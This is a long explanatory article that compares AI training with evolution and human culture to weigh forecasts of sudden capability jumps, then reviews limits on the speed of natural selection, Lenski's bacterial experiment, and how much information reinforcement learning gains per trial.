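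### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the timing by how much learning passes from one generation to the next. An animal's brain changes constantly as it learns, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and the next generation inherits only a slight shift in the species' genes. Humans began to use culture to pass on part of what they had learned, so each generation could start with some of the last one's knowledge.

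Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture. A brain that updates itself twice a second goes through about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. The estimate treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection. Pope considers this cautious because brains probably learn more efficiently, but a generation of selection tests every member of a population, while a brain update may alter a single memory. The figure is therefore very rough, but even if it is too high by a factor of a thousand, culture is still much faster.

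On this account, brains had been improving gradually, and the improvement mattered much more once learning could build up across generations.

AI training would resemble evolution only if developers trained millions of small models from scratch, deleted each one and used the results to make slight changes to the next batch's design. But they spend most of their computation on one large model, which keeps what it learns from step to step. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run. In evolution, learning steps within lifetimes outnumbered genetic updates by billions to one, and almost all of that learning was wasted. Pope sees no waste on that scale in AI training.

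Developers lose the computation spent on earlier models when they train each new one from scratch, but Pope argues that reusing it would not help much, because each leading model uses several times as much computation as the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used 11 percent as much as the newest one. If it is three, they used 50 percent as much. Either saving would be useful, but far smaller than a 100,000-fold change.

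Pope still thinks AI could advance very fast, in one of two ways. AI systems could do much of the research that improves AI, or they could gather their own training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either one to produce a smaller relative jump than humans got from culture. He also thinks developers could study both in advance, because early forms already exist.

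### Objections to Pope

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Pope's two routes are both forms of the cultural mechanism. He compares AI systems that improve AI training to people working out how to teach others, and AI systems that gather data to adults preparing lessons for children. He sees no reason why progress wouldn't accelerate by orders of magnitude if an AI could do a human researcher's work at machine speed, with many copies running at once.

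He adds that a jump within a few years would fit the historical pattern, since farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades. This is weak support, because people divide recent history more finely than the distant past, which makes almost any list of milestones seem to speed up. His point about research is stronger, but it depends on how much of AI research can be automated and how far automation speeds it up, not on evolution.

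Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that evolution provides no evidence. If human civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, we would think a sudden jump in AI less likely, so the jump that did happen should make us think it more likely. How much more depends on how likely the human jump was even if powerful optimisation doesn't generally lead to sudden jumps. Suppose we start with a 20 percent chance that it does, and that this tendency would have made the human jump certain. If the human jump had a 50 percent chance without the tendency, observing it raises the 20 percent to 33 percent. If culture would have caused the jump 95 percent of the time regardless, the 20 percent rises only to 21 percent. Pope's conclusion is therefore nearly right if culture explains the human jump as completely as he believes.

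There is reason to doubt that handing down learned behaviour was as valuable as Pope's estimate implies, because many animals already passed on more than their genes and gained little from it. Young animals imitate their parents, and some inherit useful microbes, chemical signals or structures such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same, which may help it to imitate. The most likely explanation for the small gains is that these channels carry very little information compared with speech. Inheriting a dam gives young beavers shelter but not the knowledge of how to build one, and an animal can copy a movement without learning why it works.

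Another possibility is that early humans were able to teach one another long before they knew much worth teaching. If reciting one particular 128-bit sequence gave people a 50 percent fitness advantage, a species could have been able to teach much longer sequences for a million years without benefiting until someone came across the right one. The equivalent for humans may have been a first practice or idea that made further ideas worth learning. Culture would then have become a second evolutionary search, which ran in many brains at once and continued after those people died, and it could have led to fire, language and trade.

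If that is what happened, AI's capability could still jump when it acquires some missing ingredient, even though training already preserves what AI learns. But this account gives no reason to think that such an ingredient exists for AI, or that AI still lacks it. Comparing humans with chimpanzees won't easily show which account is right, because human genes have been adapting to culture for roughly ten thousand generations, so children's unusual capacity to absorb knowledge may be a result of the jump rather than its cause.

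Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope explains only how people transmit ideas, when progress also requires them to pick out the good ones and build on them. A chess program can use the rules of the game to tell which ideas work, and a theorem-proving system can use a proof checker. Human mathematicians made progress for centuries without a proof checker by judging whether ideas made sense, and people use the same kind of judgement in law, strategy and philosophy.

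In January 2025 Byrnes thought that publicly available models could not yet do this in a way that accumulates. A person who notices that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, but a model that notices an error during a conversation starts the next one with its parameters unchanged. AI has since made great progress in mathematics, where results can be checked automatically. Byrnes expects a later system to combine all three abilities in every field. Pope's argument concerns only how learned knowledge is passed on, so it does not rule out a jump at that point.

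### How language models learn at present

Pretraining on human text doesn't correspond well to either evolution or learning within a lifetime. Evolution had no written text to draw on, and children don't start by reading a large part of the internet. This helps Pope's case, because a language model gets the benefit of thousands of years of culture in its first stage of training. It therefore can't repeat the large gain humans made when they first acquired culture.

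What happens after training fits Buckman's mapping better. Once a company releases a leading model, its parameters normally stay fixed, just as a genome doesn't change during a lifetime. Telling the model that it did a good job has no effect on its parameters (Transformer, *Teaching AI to learn*). Yet the model can still learn from what it reads in a session. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) counts this ability among the most striking features of language models.

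In Byrnes's mapping, a released model corresponds to an adult who can no longer form lasting memories. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) compares it to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who can follow a conversation but has forgotten it by the next day. The context window, the text a model can take into account at once, may hold 128,000 tokens, or about 300 pages. The model loses whatever it learns from those pages when the session ends.

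This is a weak point in Pope's argument, because a model keeps what it learns in training but loses what it picks up in each session of use. If each session is a lifetime, as in Buckman's mapping, then a popular model loses what it learned in an enormous number of lifetimes, much as animals did before culture. The size of the loss is hard to judge, since much of what a model picks up in a session concerns one person's files or preferences and would be of no use to anyone else.

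In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that in-context learning falls far short of what a person learns over the years. He says no set of notes, however good, could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes an expert. He also doesn't expect a model to understand, criticise and extend an entirely new science just because the textbook is in its context window.

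Byrnes imagines one network that learns an Atari game from scratch over a million updates, and a second that trains on a record of the first one's moves. The second network can learn to copy the first at any given stage. But once its parameters are fixed, it would have to reproduce the effect of a million parameter changes without making any, and Byrnes thinks it could manage only a few steps' worth. He argues that pretraining puts language models in the second network's position, with human learners in the first's. If he is right, learning in the context window is too limited to overtake training, and the fast inner learner that the argument for a sudden jump depends on does not yet exist. However, he relies on thought experiments here and does not measure how far current models can get with unfamiliar material.

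Developers have several ways to make learning last. The simplest is to have the model write notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model that reads and writes 500,000 tokens per task and keeps 1,000 tokens of notes. It therefore keeps one part in 500, compared with the one part in 10,000 that Pope assumed for human culture, although tokens are a crude measure of learning. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill half of a one-million-token context window after 50 days. A new version of the model then takes over the notes and condenses them. This is fairly literal cultural inheritance, and it doesn't require changing the model's parameters.

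Other methods do change the parameters after pretraining. Researchers at Georgia Tech trained existing models on news articles and questions that another language model wrote about invented events. Inc. Russia reports that their method, Synapse, raised a Llama 3.1 model's accuracy on questions about those events to 73.7 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for one of the best alternatives. The updated models were sometimes worse at recalling exact numbers, and searching a database still worked better for those.

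Some experimental models update themselves as they read. *Learning Long Context at Inference*, by Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues, describes a method that stores a long text by training the model on it. NVIDIA reports results for the method in models with 3 billion parameters. Another design, Hope, has layers that change at different speeds. In one test, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few written texts. With ordinary learning in the context window, a model largely lost the first language when it learned the second, but a version of Hope with three speeds kept nearly all of it.

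If such methods work at full scale, training and use will no longer be separate stages, and AI will look more like Byrnes's picture of learning within a lifetime. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that capabilities could then rise quickly, because models already have vast knowledge and learn well within a session, and lack only a way to connect the two. Cost may slow this down, because companies now serve many users with one shared set of parameters, and serving them would be more expensive if every user's copy learned different things.

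### Forecasts that hold under either mapping

AI development doesn't have to take the billions of years that evolution took. In Buckman's comparison, gradient descent replaces selection with a far more efficient calculation, and in Byrnes's, engineers do the work that evolution did. In both cases, the model also learns from text that humans took thousands of years to produce.

AI systems that keep what they learn in use should also improve faster than ones that lose it, other things being equal. If training corresponds to evolution, this change would be like the arrival of culture. If it corresponds to learning within a lifetime, the change would be like recovering normal memory. We can't estimate the size of the gain from either comparison, and the human figure doesn't carry over because language models already have a written culture and can keep notes.

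Deciding whether AI training is more like evolution or learning within a lifetime does not settle how sudden progress will be. Pope and Byrnes both reject evolution as a model of AI training, yet Pope expects smaller jumps in capability than the one humans made, while Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), expects a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI to emerge suddenly. Byrnes takes the human brain as proof that a fairly simple and much better learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet, but concedes that very profitable technologies seldom advance through sudden leaps that somebody could have made years earlier. They disagree largely about how much better than today's methods a learning algorithm could be, and whether developers will get there in one step or many.

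## How fast does natural selection improve organisms, and does it slow down?

Natural selection improves a population quickly when its members differ a lot in heritable fitness, and slowly when they are alike. Biologists' estimates of the maximum speed range from a fraction of a bit to thousands of bits per generation, depending on how they define information and how many genes selection acts on at once. In the longest-running laboratory experiment on evolution, bacteria have kept improving for tens of thousands of generations, but much more slowly than at the start.

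### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher showed that selection raises a population's mean fitness at a rate equal to the heritable variance in fitness. His result is the Price equation with fitness as the trait. Suppose half the bacteria in a flask grow at a rate of 1.0 per hour and half at 1.2. Each rate differs from the mean of 1.1 by 0.1, so the variance is 0.01, and the mean rises by about 0.01 in the first hour. If the rates were 1.0 and 1.4, the variance would be 0.04 and the mean would rise four times as fast.

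The theorem covers only the change in mean fitness that selection causes. Harmful mutations and a worsening environment can lower mean fitness at the same time, so a population with plenty of variance may not improve. Selection also uses up the variance, as it did in the test tube of RNA, so the rate of improvement eventually depends on the supply of useful mutations.

### Haldane's cost of selection

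In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many deaths it takes to replace one gene variant with another. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane's Dilemma*, works through the calculation. Let *p* be the new variant's share of the population, *q* the old variant's share, and *s* the old variant's disadvantage. In each generation, a fraction *sq* of the population dies or fails to reproduce because it has the old variant. Meanwhile, the new variant's share grows by about *spq*. Dividing one by the other gives 1/*p* deaths per unit of progress, and adding these up from the starting share *p*<sub>0</sub> to 1 gives the total cost:

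*C* = ln(1/*p*<sub>0</sub>)

A new mutation in a population of 1,000 starts at a share of 0.001, so *C* is 6.9 and the replacement takes about 6,900 deaths. The advantage *s* cancels out, so a very useful mutation requires as many deaths as a slightly useful one, though it spreads sooner.

In species with two copies of each gene, selection can have to remove far more individuals to spread a beneficial variant. If the variant has no effect unless an individual has two copies, selection can't act on it while its effect is hidden. When such a variant starts at one in 10,000, the total removed over all generations is about 10,000 times the population size. Haldane took 30 times the population size as typical and assumed that selection could remove 10 percent of a population per generation, which allows one replacement every 300 generations. Nelson estimates that at most 500,000 generations have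 passed since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. That is enough for about 1,700 replacements in each line, yet the two genomes differ at some 30 million places.

One answer to this dilemma is that most of those differences spread by chance and had no effect on fitness. The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed this in the neutral theory of molecular evolution, and according to Nelson, his main reason was Haldane's cost. Another answer is that a single death can count towards many replacements.

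Nelson rejects the second answer and gives an example based on an argument by the biologist George Williams. Suppose 10,000 beneficial mutations are spreading, a typical individual lacks 1,000 of them, and lacking each one reduces its number of offspring by 1 percent. An individual with all 10,000 would leave over 23,000 times as many offspring as a typical one, which no mammal could do, but no such individual would exist. If offspring inherit the mutations independently, the number an individual lacks has a standard deviation of only 30. About one individual in 700 would lack 910 or fewer, and an individual lacking 910 would leave about 2.5 times as many offspring as a typical one. Selection could therefore act on all 10,000 mutations at once without impossibly large families.

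### From deaths to bits

In 1961 Kimura expressed the cost of selection as information. Selecting a variant that starts at one in 1,000 takes log<sub>2</sub>(1,000), or about 10 bits. Haldane's cost for the same change is ln(1,000), or 6.9, so the two are the same quantity in different units. If selection removes 10 percent of the population per generation, as Haldane assumed, it supplies about 0.14 bits per generation.

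Larger families allow more selection. If each pair of parents has 16 offspring and the population stays the same size, an average of two survive to breed. Selection then keeps one in eight, which supplies at most log<sub>2</sub>(8) = 3 bits. Accidental deaths reduce this amount, so selection supplies the full 3 bits only if heritable differences alone decide which offspring survive. With four offspring per pair, the maximum is 1 bit.

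Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit of this form that was first published in 1995. The limit is about log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits per generation, where *N* is the number of offspring per pair. Worden counts information in an organism's traits, not its DNA. A population gains one bit if its eye colors go from half blue and half brown to all blue, or if the spread of its body weights halves. The limit applies to the total across all traits, so each trait typically gains only a small fraction of a bit per generation.

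Worden expects the brain's design to gain less than one bit per generation. If human generations last 25 years, that is at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, over the past two million years. Human intelligence would then have required very little new information beyond what the mammalian brain already contained.

### MacKay's faster limit

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone, and on the order of √*G* bits with recombination.

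The square root comes from how much random genomes differ. Random 10,000-bit genomes average 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. The better half of a bell curve averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors average about 5,040 good bits. If offspring are copies of single parents, the descendants of one genome soon take over, and further progress depends on new mutations. If offspring mix two parents' genomes, they combine good bits from different survivors and still vary about as much as the previous generation, so selection can add roughly another 40 good bits. The gains shrink as bad bits run out. When 99 percent of the bits are good, the standard deviation is only 10 and the gain is about 8 bits.

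Worden objects that fitness is more like a product than a sum of independent contributions, because a chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails. This change alone would not slow MacKay's model, because selection in it depends only on which genomes rank in the top half, and the ranking stays the same if every good bit multiplies fitness by the same amount. The objection is much stronger for mutations that help only in combination, as when a new organ needs several parts to work at all. Simulations by Cohen and Kessler, in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, support MacKay's conclusion about the benefit of recombination, but they also add up the effects of genes, so they don't test Worden's objection.

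Worden also argues that MacKay's good bits do not measure information. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, offers a stricter measure. He imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by breeding flies and releasing them. A colleague outside catches one fly and reads its genome. The most information the prisoner could send this way is the most that selection can put into a genome. In a simple model, a position in the genome carries one bit if it is certain to hold the intended variant, 0.03 bits if the chance is 60 percent, and nothing if the chance is 50 percent.

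By this measure, the first generation in the example gains about half a bit, because it raises the chance at each place from 50 to 50.4 percent. But the population reaches nearly 10,000 bits after a few hundred generations, an average of dozens per generation. MacKay's population therefore starts within Worden's limit and later exceeds it.

### How population size changes the limit

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They define information as the degree to which selection makes some outcomes more likely than they would be without it. They apply this to the state of the whole population, to individual genomes and to traits. The information in traits can't exceed the information in genomes, which can't exceed the information in the population. A limit for the population therefore covers the other two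 as well:

gain per generation ≤ *kNC*

Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. *C* measures differences in fitness in bits and can't exceed 3 in the example with 16 offspring. Kimura's and Worden's limits correspond to *C* alone. For a sexual population of 10,000, the new limit is 60,000 bits instead of 3.

A population can approach this limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Suppose a mutation appears in one member of an asexual population of 100. Without selection, it has a 1 percent chance of taking over. If only its carrier reproduces, it is certain to take over in one generation, but this takes 6.6 bits of selection to gain 6.6 bits of information. Very weak selection raises the 1 percent chance only slightly and gains a tiny amount of information, but it uses about a hundredth as much selection per bit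 gained. Strong selection is less efficient because it also controls how fast the mutation spreads, and only the final outcome counts as information. Earlier limits were stricter because their derivations did not account for chance.

By this reasoning, selection could fill 10 percent of the human genome with information in about a million generations, at 600 bits per generation. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. The factor *N* means that large populations can gain more because they test more individuals, but the limit is still only a few bits per individual.

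### The 25-megabyte estimate

Selection also has to preserve information against copying errors. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much it could preserve. In mammals, about one in every 100 million DNA bases (letters) mutates each generation. Removing a harmful mutation takes one death or failure to reproduce. Yudkowsky argued that if selection supplies about one bit per generation, it can protect only about 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes at two bits per base.

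A simulation that Yudkowsky wrote to check the argument contradicted it. A summary on the discussion site LessWrong traces the mistake to the assumption that one death removes only one mutation, when the individuals that die tend to carry more harmful mutations than average. If *G* bases matter and each mutates with probability *u*, each genome gains about *uG* mutations per generation. Removing the worse half of the population lowers the average number of mutations per genome by roughly √*G*. The gain and the loss are equal when *G* is about 1/*u*², which is 10<sup>16</sup> bases for mammals, millions of times the length of the human genome. Watkins derives the same inverse-square rule for sexual populations, and a much lower limit, proportional to log(*N*)/*u*, for asexual ones. The higher limit assumes that mutations act independently and that a worse genome never survives in place of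 a better one.

In a comment on the post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that selection doesn't have to choose each useful base individually. For example, a copied gene that changes slightly may take on a new function, so a few selected changes can produce a long stretch of useful DNA. Yudkowsky replied that selection must still protect every useful base from copying errors. He was right, but the simulation showed that this protection takes far less selection than he had assumed.

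Although the argument fails, the human genome could still contain 25 megabytes of useful information or less. According to Hledík and colleagues, less than 15 percent of the genome shows detectable selection, which would amount to about 110 megabytes at most. The failure matters for forecasts because people sometimes treat one bit per generation as evolution's known speed. The true speed could be much higher or lower, so dividing an AI system's learning rate by one bit per generation doesn't reliably measure how much faster AI improves.

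### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Experiments avoid the problem of defining information, because researchers can measure fitness directly. The biologist Richard Lenski began the best-known one in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. Each day, the laboratory moves 1 percent of each population into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out. That takes about 6.6 doublings a day, or about 2,400 generations a year. Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025) reports that the experiment had reached 82,000 generations by 2025.

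The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later, so researchers can mix evolved bacteria with their ancestors and compare how fast each grows as they compete. A fitness of 1.5 means the evolved bacteria double 15 times while the ancestors double 10 times.

Early gains were large. Lenski, quoted by IFLScience, describes one population whose fitness rose about 30 percent in its first 2,000 generations, in three steps of about 10 percent. The gains came in steps because a mutation has little effect on the population's average fitness while it is rare. A mutation with a 10 percent advantage takes about 200 generations to spread from one cell in a million to half the population, but only about 30 more to reach 90 percent.

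In 2013 Lenski's group fitted two formulas to the average fitness *w* after *t* generations, using data from the first 50,000:

*w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4,431)

*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)<sup>0.095</sup>

The first curve, a hyperbola, levels off at 1.70. The second, a power law, keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Each has two adjustable numbers, so neither has an advantage in flexibility.

| Generations | Fitness on the curve with a ceiling | Fitness on the power law |
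|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The power law fitted better and also predicted later results from earlier ones, whereas the hyperbola kept predicting too little improvement. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested both curves on new data in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. To measure small differences precisely, they used a 40,000-generation strain as the opponent instead of the much weaker ancestor.

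Fitness rose by 5.1 percent between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9 percent and the hyperbola 1.3 percent. All nine populations improved, and the average gain was no smaller in the second 10,000 generations than in the first, though the measurements were too noisy to rule out a slight slowdown. These results rule out a fitness ceiling of 1.70, but not one far above the present level.

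Under the power law, each doubling of the number of generations eventually raises fitness by about 7 percent, and each tenfold increase raises it by about 24 percent. The bacteria could therefore improve indefinitely, but each further 24 percent gain would take about ten times as many generations as the one before.

A smooth curve also leaves out rare breakthroughs. The flasks contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved to eat it and became dense enough to make its flask look cloudier. None of the other 11 had done so by 60,000 generations. Lenski and colleagues left this population out of their 2015 measurements because the standard test no longer worked on it, so their curve describes steady refinement better than it describes innovation.

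### Does the slowdown depend on how fitness is measured?

A plateau can come from the way researchers calculate fitness. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* (Fink and Manhart, 2026) compares fitness per generation, as Lenski's group measures it, with fitness per daily growth cycle. Suppose an evolved strain doubles seven times in a day while its ancestor doubles five times. Its fitness per cycle is its lead of two doublings, and its fitness per generation is the ratio, 1.4. If a later strain uses more food per cell, both it and the ancestor may grow less, doubling six and four times. The lead is still two doublings, but the ratio has risen to 1.5, so fitness has plateaued when measured per cycle but is still rising when measured per generation.

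Fink and Manhart reanalysed the competitions from Lenski's experiment and found the same long-term trend with both measures, so the slowing but continuing rise in fitness does not result from the choice of measure. However, the rankings of the 12 populations did change, including which one was fittest.

### Why the gains shrink

Diminishing-returns epistasis is part of the explanation. Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. In the diminishing-returns form, a beneficial mutation helps less in a fitter organism. The original bacteria took about an hour to start growing after each transfer. A mutation that halves this delay saves 30 minutes, but if other mutations have already cut the delay to 10 minutes, the same mutation saves only five.

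*Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution* (Couce, Limdi and colleagues, 2024) measured how the effects of available mutations had changed after 50,000 generations. The researchers inserted DNA into every gene of the ancestral and evolved bacteria, then tested the resulting mutants in competition. The share of harmful insertions had changed little, but highly beneficial insertions had become much rarer. Insertions usually disable a gene, so the experiment doesn't show whether mutations that fine-tune a gene have also become rarer.

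Competition between beneficial mutations, called clonal interference, also limits the speed. Suppose one cell acquires a mutation that raises fitness by 10 percent and another acquires one that raises it by 5 percent. Both lineages outgrow the rest, then the first displaces the second. Because the bacteria don't exchange genes, the 5 percent mutation disappears unless it happens again in the first lineage. A larger population produces more beneficial mutations but also loses more of them this way. *Analytic approach to the evolutionary effects of genetic exchange* finds that this limits the rate of improvement once a population is even moderately large. Recombination reduces the loss, for the same reason it speeds up MacKay's model.

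*What is adaptation by natural selection?* explains that a simple model with both effects produces a power law. Several of the 12 populations evolved higher mutation rates, and the model also correctly predicted that such populations would improve faster. Evidence from other organisms is weaker. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* found that the power law was the most probable of several models for yeast too, but it could not reject the others, and the yeast had evolved for only about 500 generations.

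Fast progress can resume when the environment changes. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* reports that bacteria from Lenski's experiment gained 56 percent in fitness in 1,000 generations when nitrogen became the scarce nutrient. Similar gains had taken at least 20,000 generations in Lenski's experiment. Another 1,000 generations in the original conditions brought no significant gain. After 50,000 generations, the power law predicts a gain of only 0.2 percent in the next 1,000, so this result isn't evidence of a ceiling. The bacteria could still evolve, but they had already acquired most of the large improvements for their original environment.

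### Peaks that take too long to reach

Biologists often picture evolution as climbing a landscape in which height is fitness. A local peak is a genome that no single mutation can improve. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) uses the theory of computation to show that a population may not reach a local peak soon, even in a constant environment, contrary to what biologists have usually assumed.

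If each mutation is either helpful or harmful regardless of the rest of the genome, a population reaches peak fitness quickly, in at most *n* improvements for *n* genes with two variants each. But sometimes a mutation helps when combined with some genes and harms when combined with others, which is called sign epistasis. A population may then have to gain a mutation, lose it after other genes change, and later gain it again.

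Kaznatcheev studied a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on *K* other genes. When *K* is 2 or more, some fitness landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. Recombination and larger mutations don't remove the problem. If a standard but unproven assumption in computer science is correct, no evolutionary process can efficiently reach a local peak on all such landscapes.

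A fitness peak can be hard to reach even when it is the only one. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes one of Kaznatcheev's constructed landscapes, which has 2*n* genes. A population that always adopts the fittest available mutant takes 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> − 2 steps to reach the peak. That is 6 steps with four genes and about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> with 100 genes, although the peak differs from the starting genome in only two genes. At one step every 20 minutes, the 100-gene climb would take about 86 billion years.

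These are worst cases, and biologists don't know how common they are in nature. When Kaznatcheev wrote, most experiments that had mapped every combination of mutations covered only four or five genes or positions, too few to reveal such long paths. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) reports that if the links between interacting genes form a tree, with no loops, a population always reaches a local peak in a small number of steps. But Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) found in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* that the time to find a new biological function can grow exponentially with the length of the gene sequence, even when selection favours changes towards that function across a broad region of possible sequences.

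A hard landscape would explain why Lenski's bacteria are still improving, since every step on a long path is an improvement, however small. An easy landscape could also explain it, because the bacteria may not have had time to acquire every useful mutation. If useful mutations spread one after another and each took 200 generations, only 300 could spread in 60,000 generations, and a genome with millions of bases may well have more than 300 possible useful mutations.

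## How much does an AI system learn from each trial?

An AI system learns at most one bit from a trial that ends in a plain "right" or "wrong", and much less if it nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. Pretraining provides far more information for the same computation. Reinforcement learning can still improve a model within dozens of updates, because the few bits it provides are about the task itself and the model has already learned most of what the task requires in pretraining. Richer feedback speeds up learning, but by much less than you would expect from counting bits.

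### Being told the answer and being told "wrong"

Suppose a model has to choose among 1,024 equally likely answers. If training shows it the right one, it gains log<sub>2</sub>(1,024) = 10 bits. In RL, the model guesses, and the reward indicates only whether the guess was right. A wrong guess rules out one answer, which gives 0.0014 bits. A right guess gives the full 10 bits but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. The average is 0.011 bits per trial, about 1/900 of what the model would gain from seeing the answer.

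In general, if a model gives the right answer with probability *p*, being told the answer yields −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. Being told only "right" or "wrong" yields, on average, at most the entropy of *p*:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

The last column of the table shows how often a group of eight answers contains both successes and failures, which GRPO needs in order to learn.

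| Success rate | Bits from the answer | Average bits from "right" or "wrong" | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 | 57% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 57% |

Being told "right" or "wrong" can't provide more information than being told the answer, because anyone who knows the answer can tell whether a guess was right. The last row seems to show otherwise because −log<sub>2</sub> *p* measures the surprise of one outcome, here a likely one, while the entropy is an average that includes the rare and surprising failures.

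*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, describes a test in which small networks had to memorise a number between 1 and *N*. Networks that saw the number learned it in two trials, whatever *N* was. Networks that found out only whether they were right took 19 trials when *N* was 10, 129 when it was 100 and 599 when it was 500. Counting bits should work best on this kind of task, because there is nothing to learn except the answer.

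### Why RL works best at middling success rates

RL gets the most information from tasks that a model completes about half the time, and a weak model may take a long time to reach that success rate. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, as the scaling of pretraining suggests, a model that starts with one success in 100,000 trials spends four fifths of its training below one success in ten. Each of those trials yields less than half a bit of information.

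*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected improvement has a lower bound set by the variance of success, *p*(1 − *p*), which is also highest at one half. In the paper's experiments, models trained on questions of middling difficulty gained up to 12 percent in less than half as many updates as standard GRPO. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) reports that on Countdown, choosing questions with a predicted success rate of 0.5 worked better than aiming for 0.3 or 0.7. Aiming for 0.3 brought in too many questions that the model never solved, and aiming for 0.7 brought in too many that it always solved.

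The same pattern appears within a single training run. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model answered each mathematics question 256 times before RL. After RL, its success rate rose substantially on questions it had already solved fairly often, but hardly at all on those it had almost never solved.

Developers can adjust tasks that are too easy or too hard to bring the model's success rate closer to 50 percent. If a model solves a problem 99 percent of the time, each trial yields only 0.08 bits of information. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) proposes starting the model partway through one of its own failed attempts, so that it has to recover from a mistake. When a game program plays against copies of itself, its success rate stays near 50 percent as it improves, which may be one reason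 this kind of training has worked so well.

It is harder to train a model on tasks it never completes. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model to find paths through graphs, starting from a success rate of zero. Rewards for intermediate steps, incentives for variety and better ways of assigning credit all failed. The model learned the hard task once they added easier examples to the training set, without changing the algorithm.

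Partial credit has worked in some other cases. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model had never written a fully correct program for a set of coding problems. Giving it credit for each test its programs passed raised its rate of full success to somewhere below 1 percent. The researchers then rewarded only full success, and after a period of searching the model suddenly found the strategy it needed. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a right-or-wrong reward was enough for mazes, which the model could often solve at the start, but gave little useful signal on two harder puzzles, where partial credit helped. Partial credit probably helps only if some failures score higher than others and the higher-scoring ones are closer to a solution.

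Another remedy is mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model predicts text chosen to resemble the target tasks. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model that had stopped improving under RL began to improve steadily after further training on text rich in particular reasoning habits. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL raised Pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL tasks were at the edge of the model's ability. This would explain some of the conflicting results on whether RL extends a model's abilities or only makes them more reliable.

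### Is RL a million times less efficient than pretraining?

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared pretraining and reinforcement learning by the computation each needs. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information. Most tokens carry less for a model that already predicts text well, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

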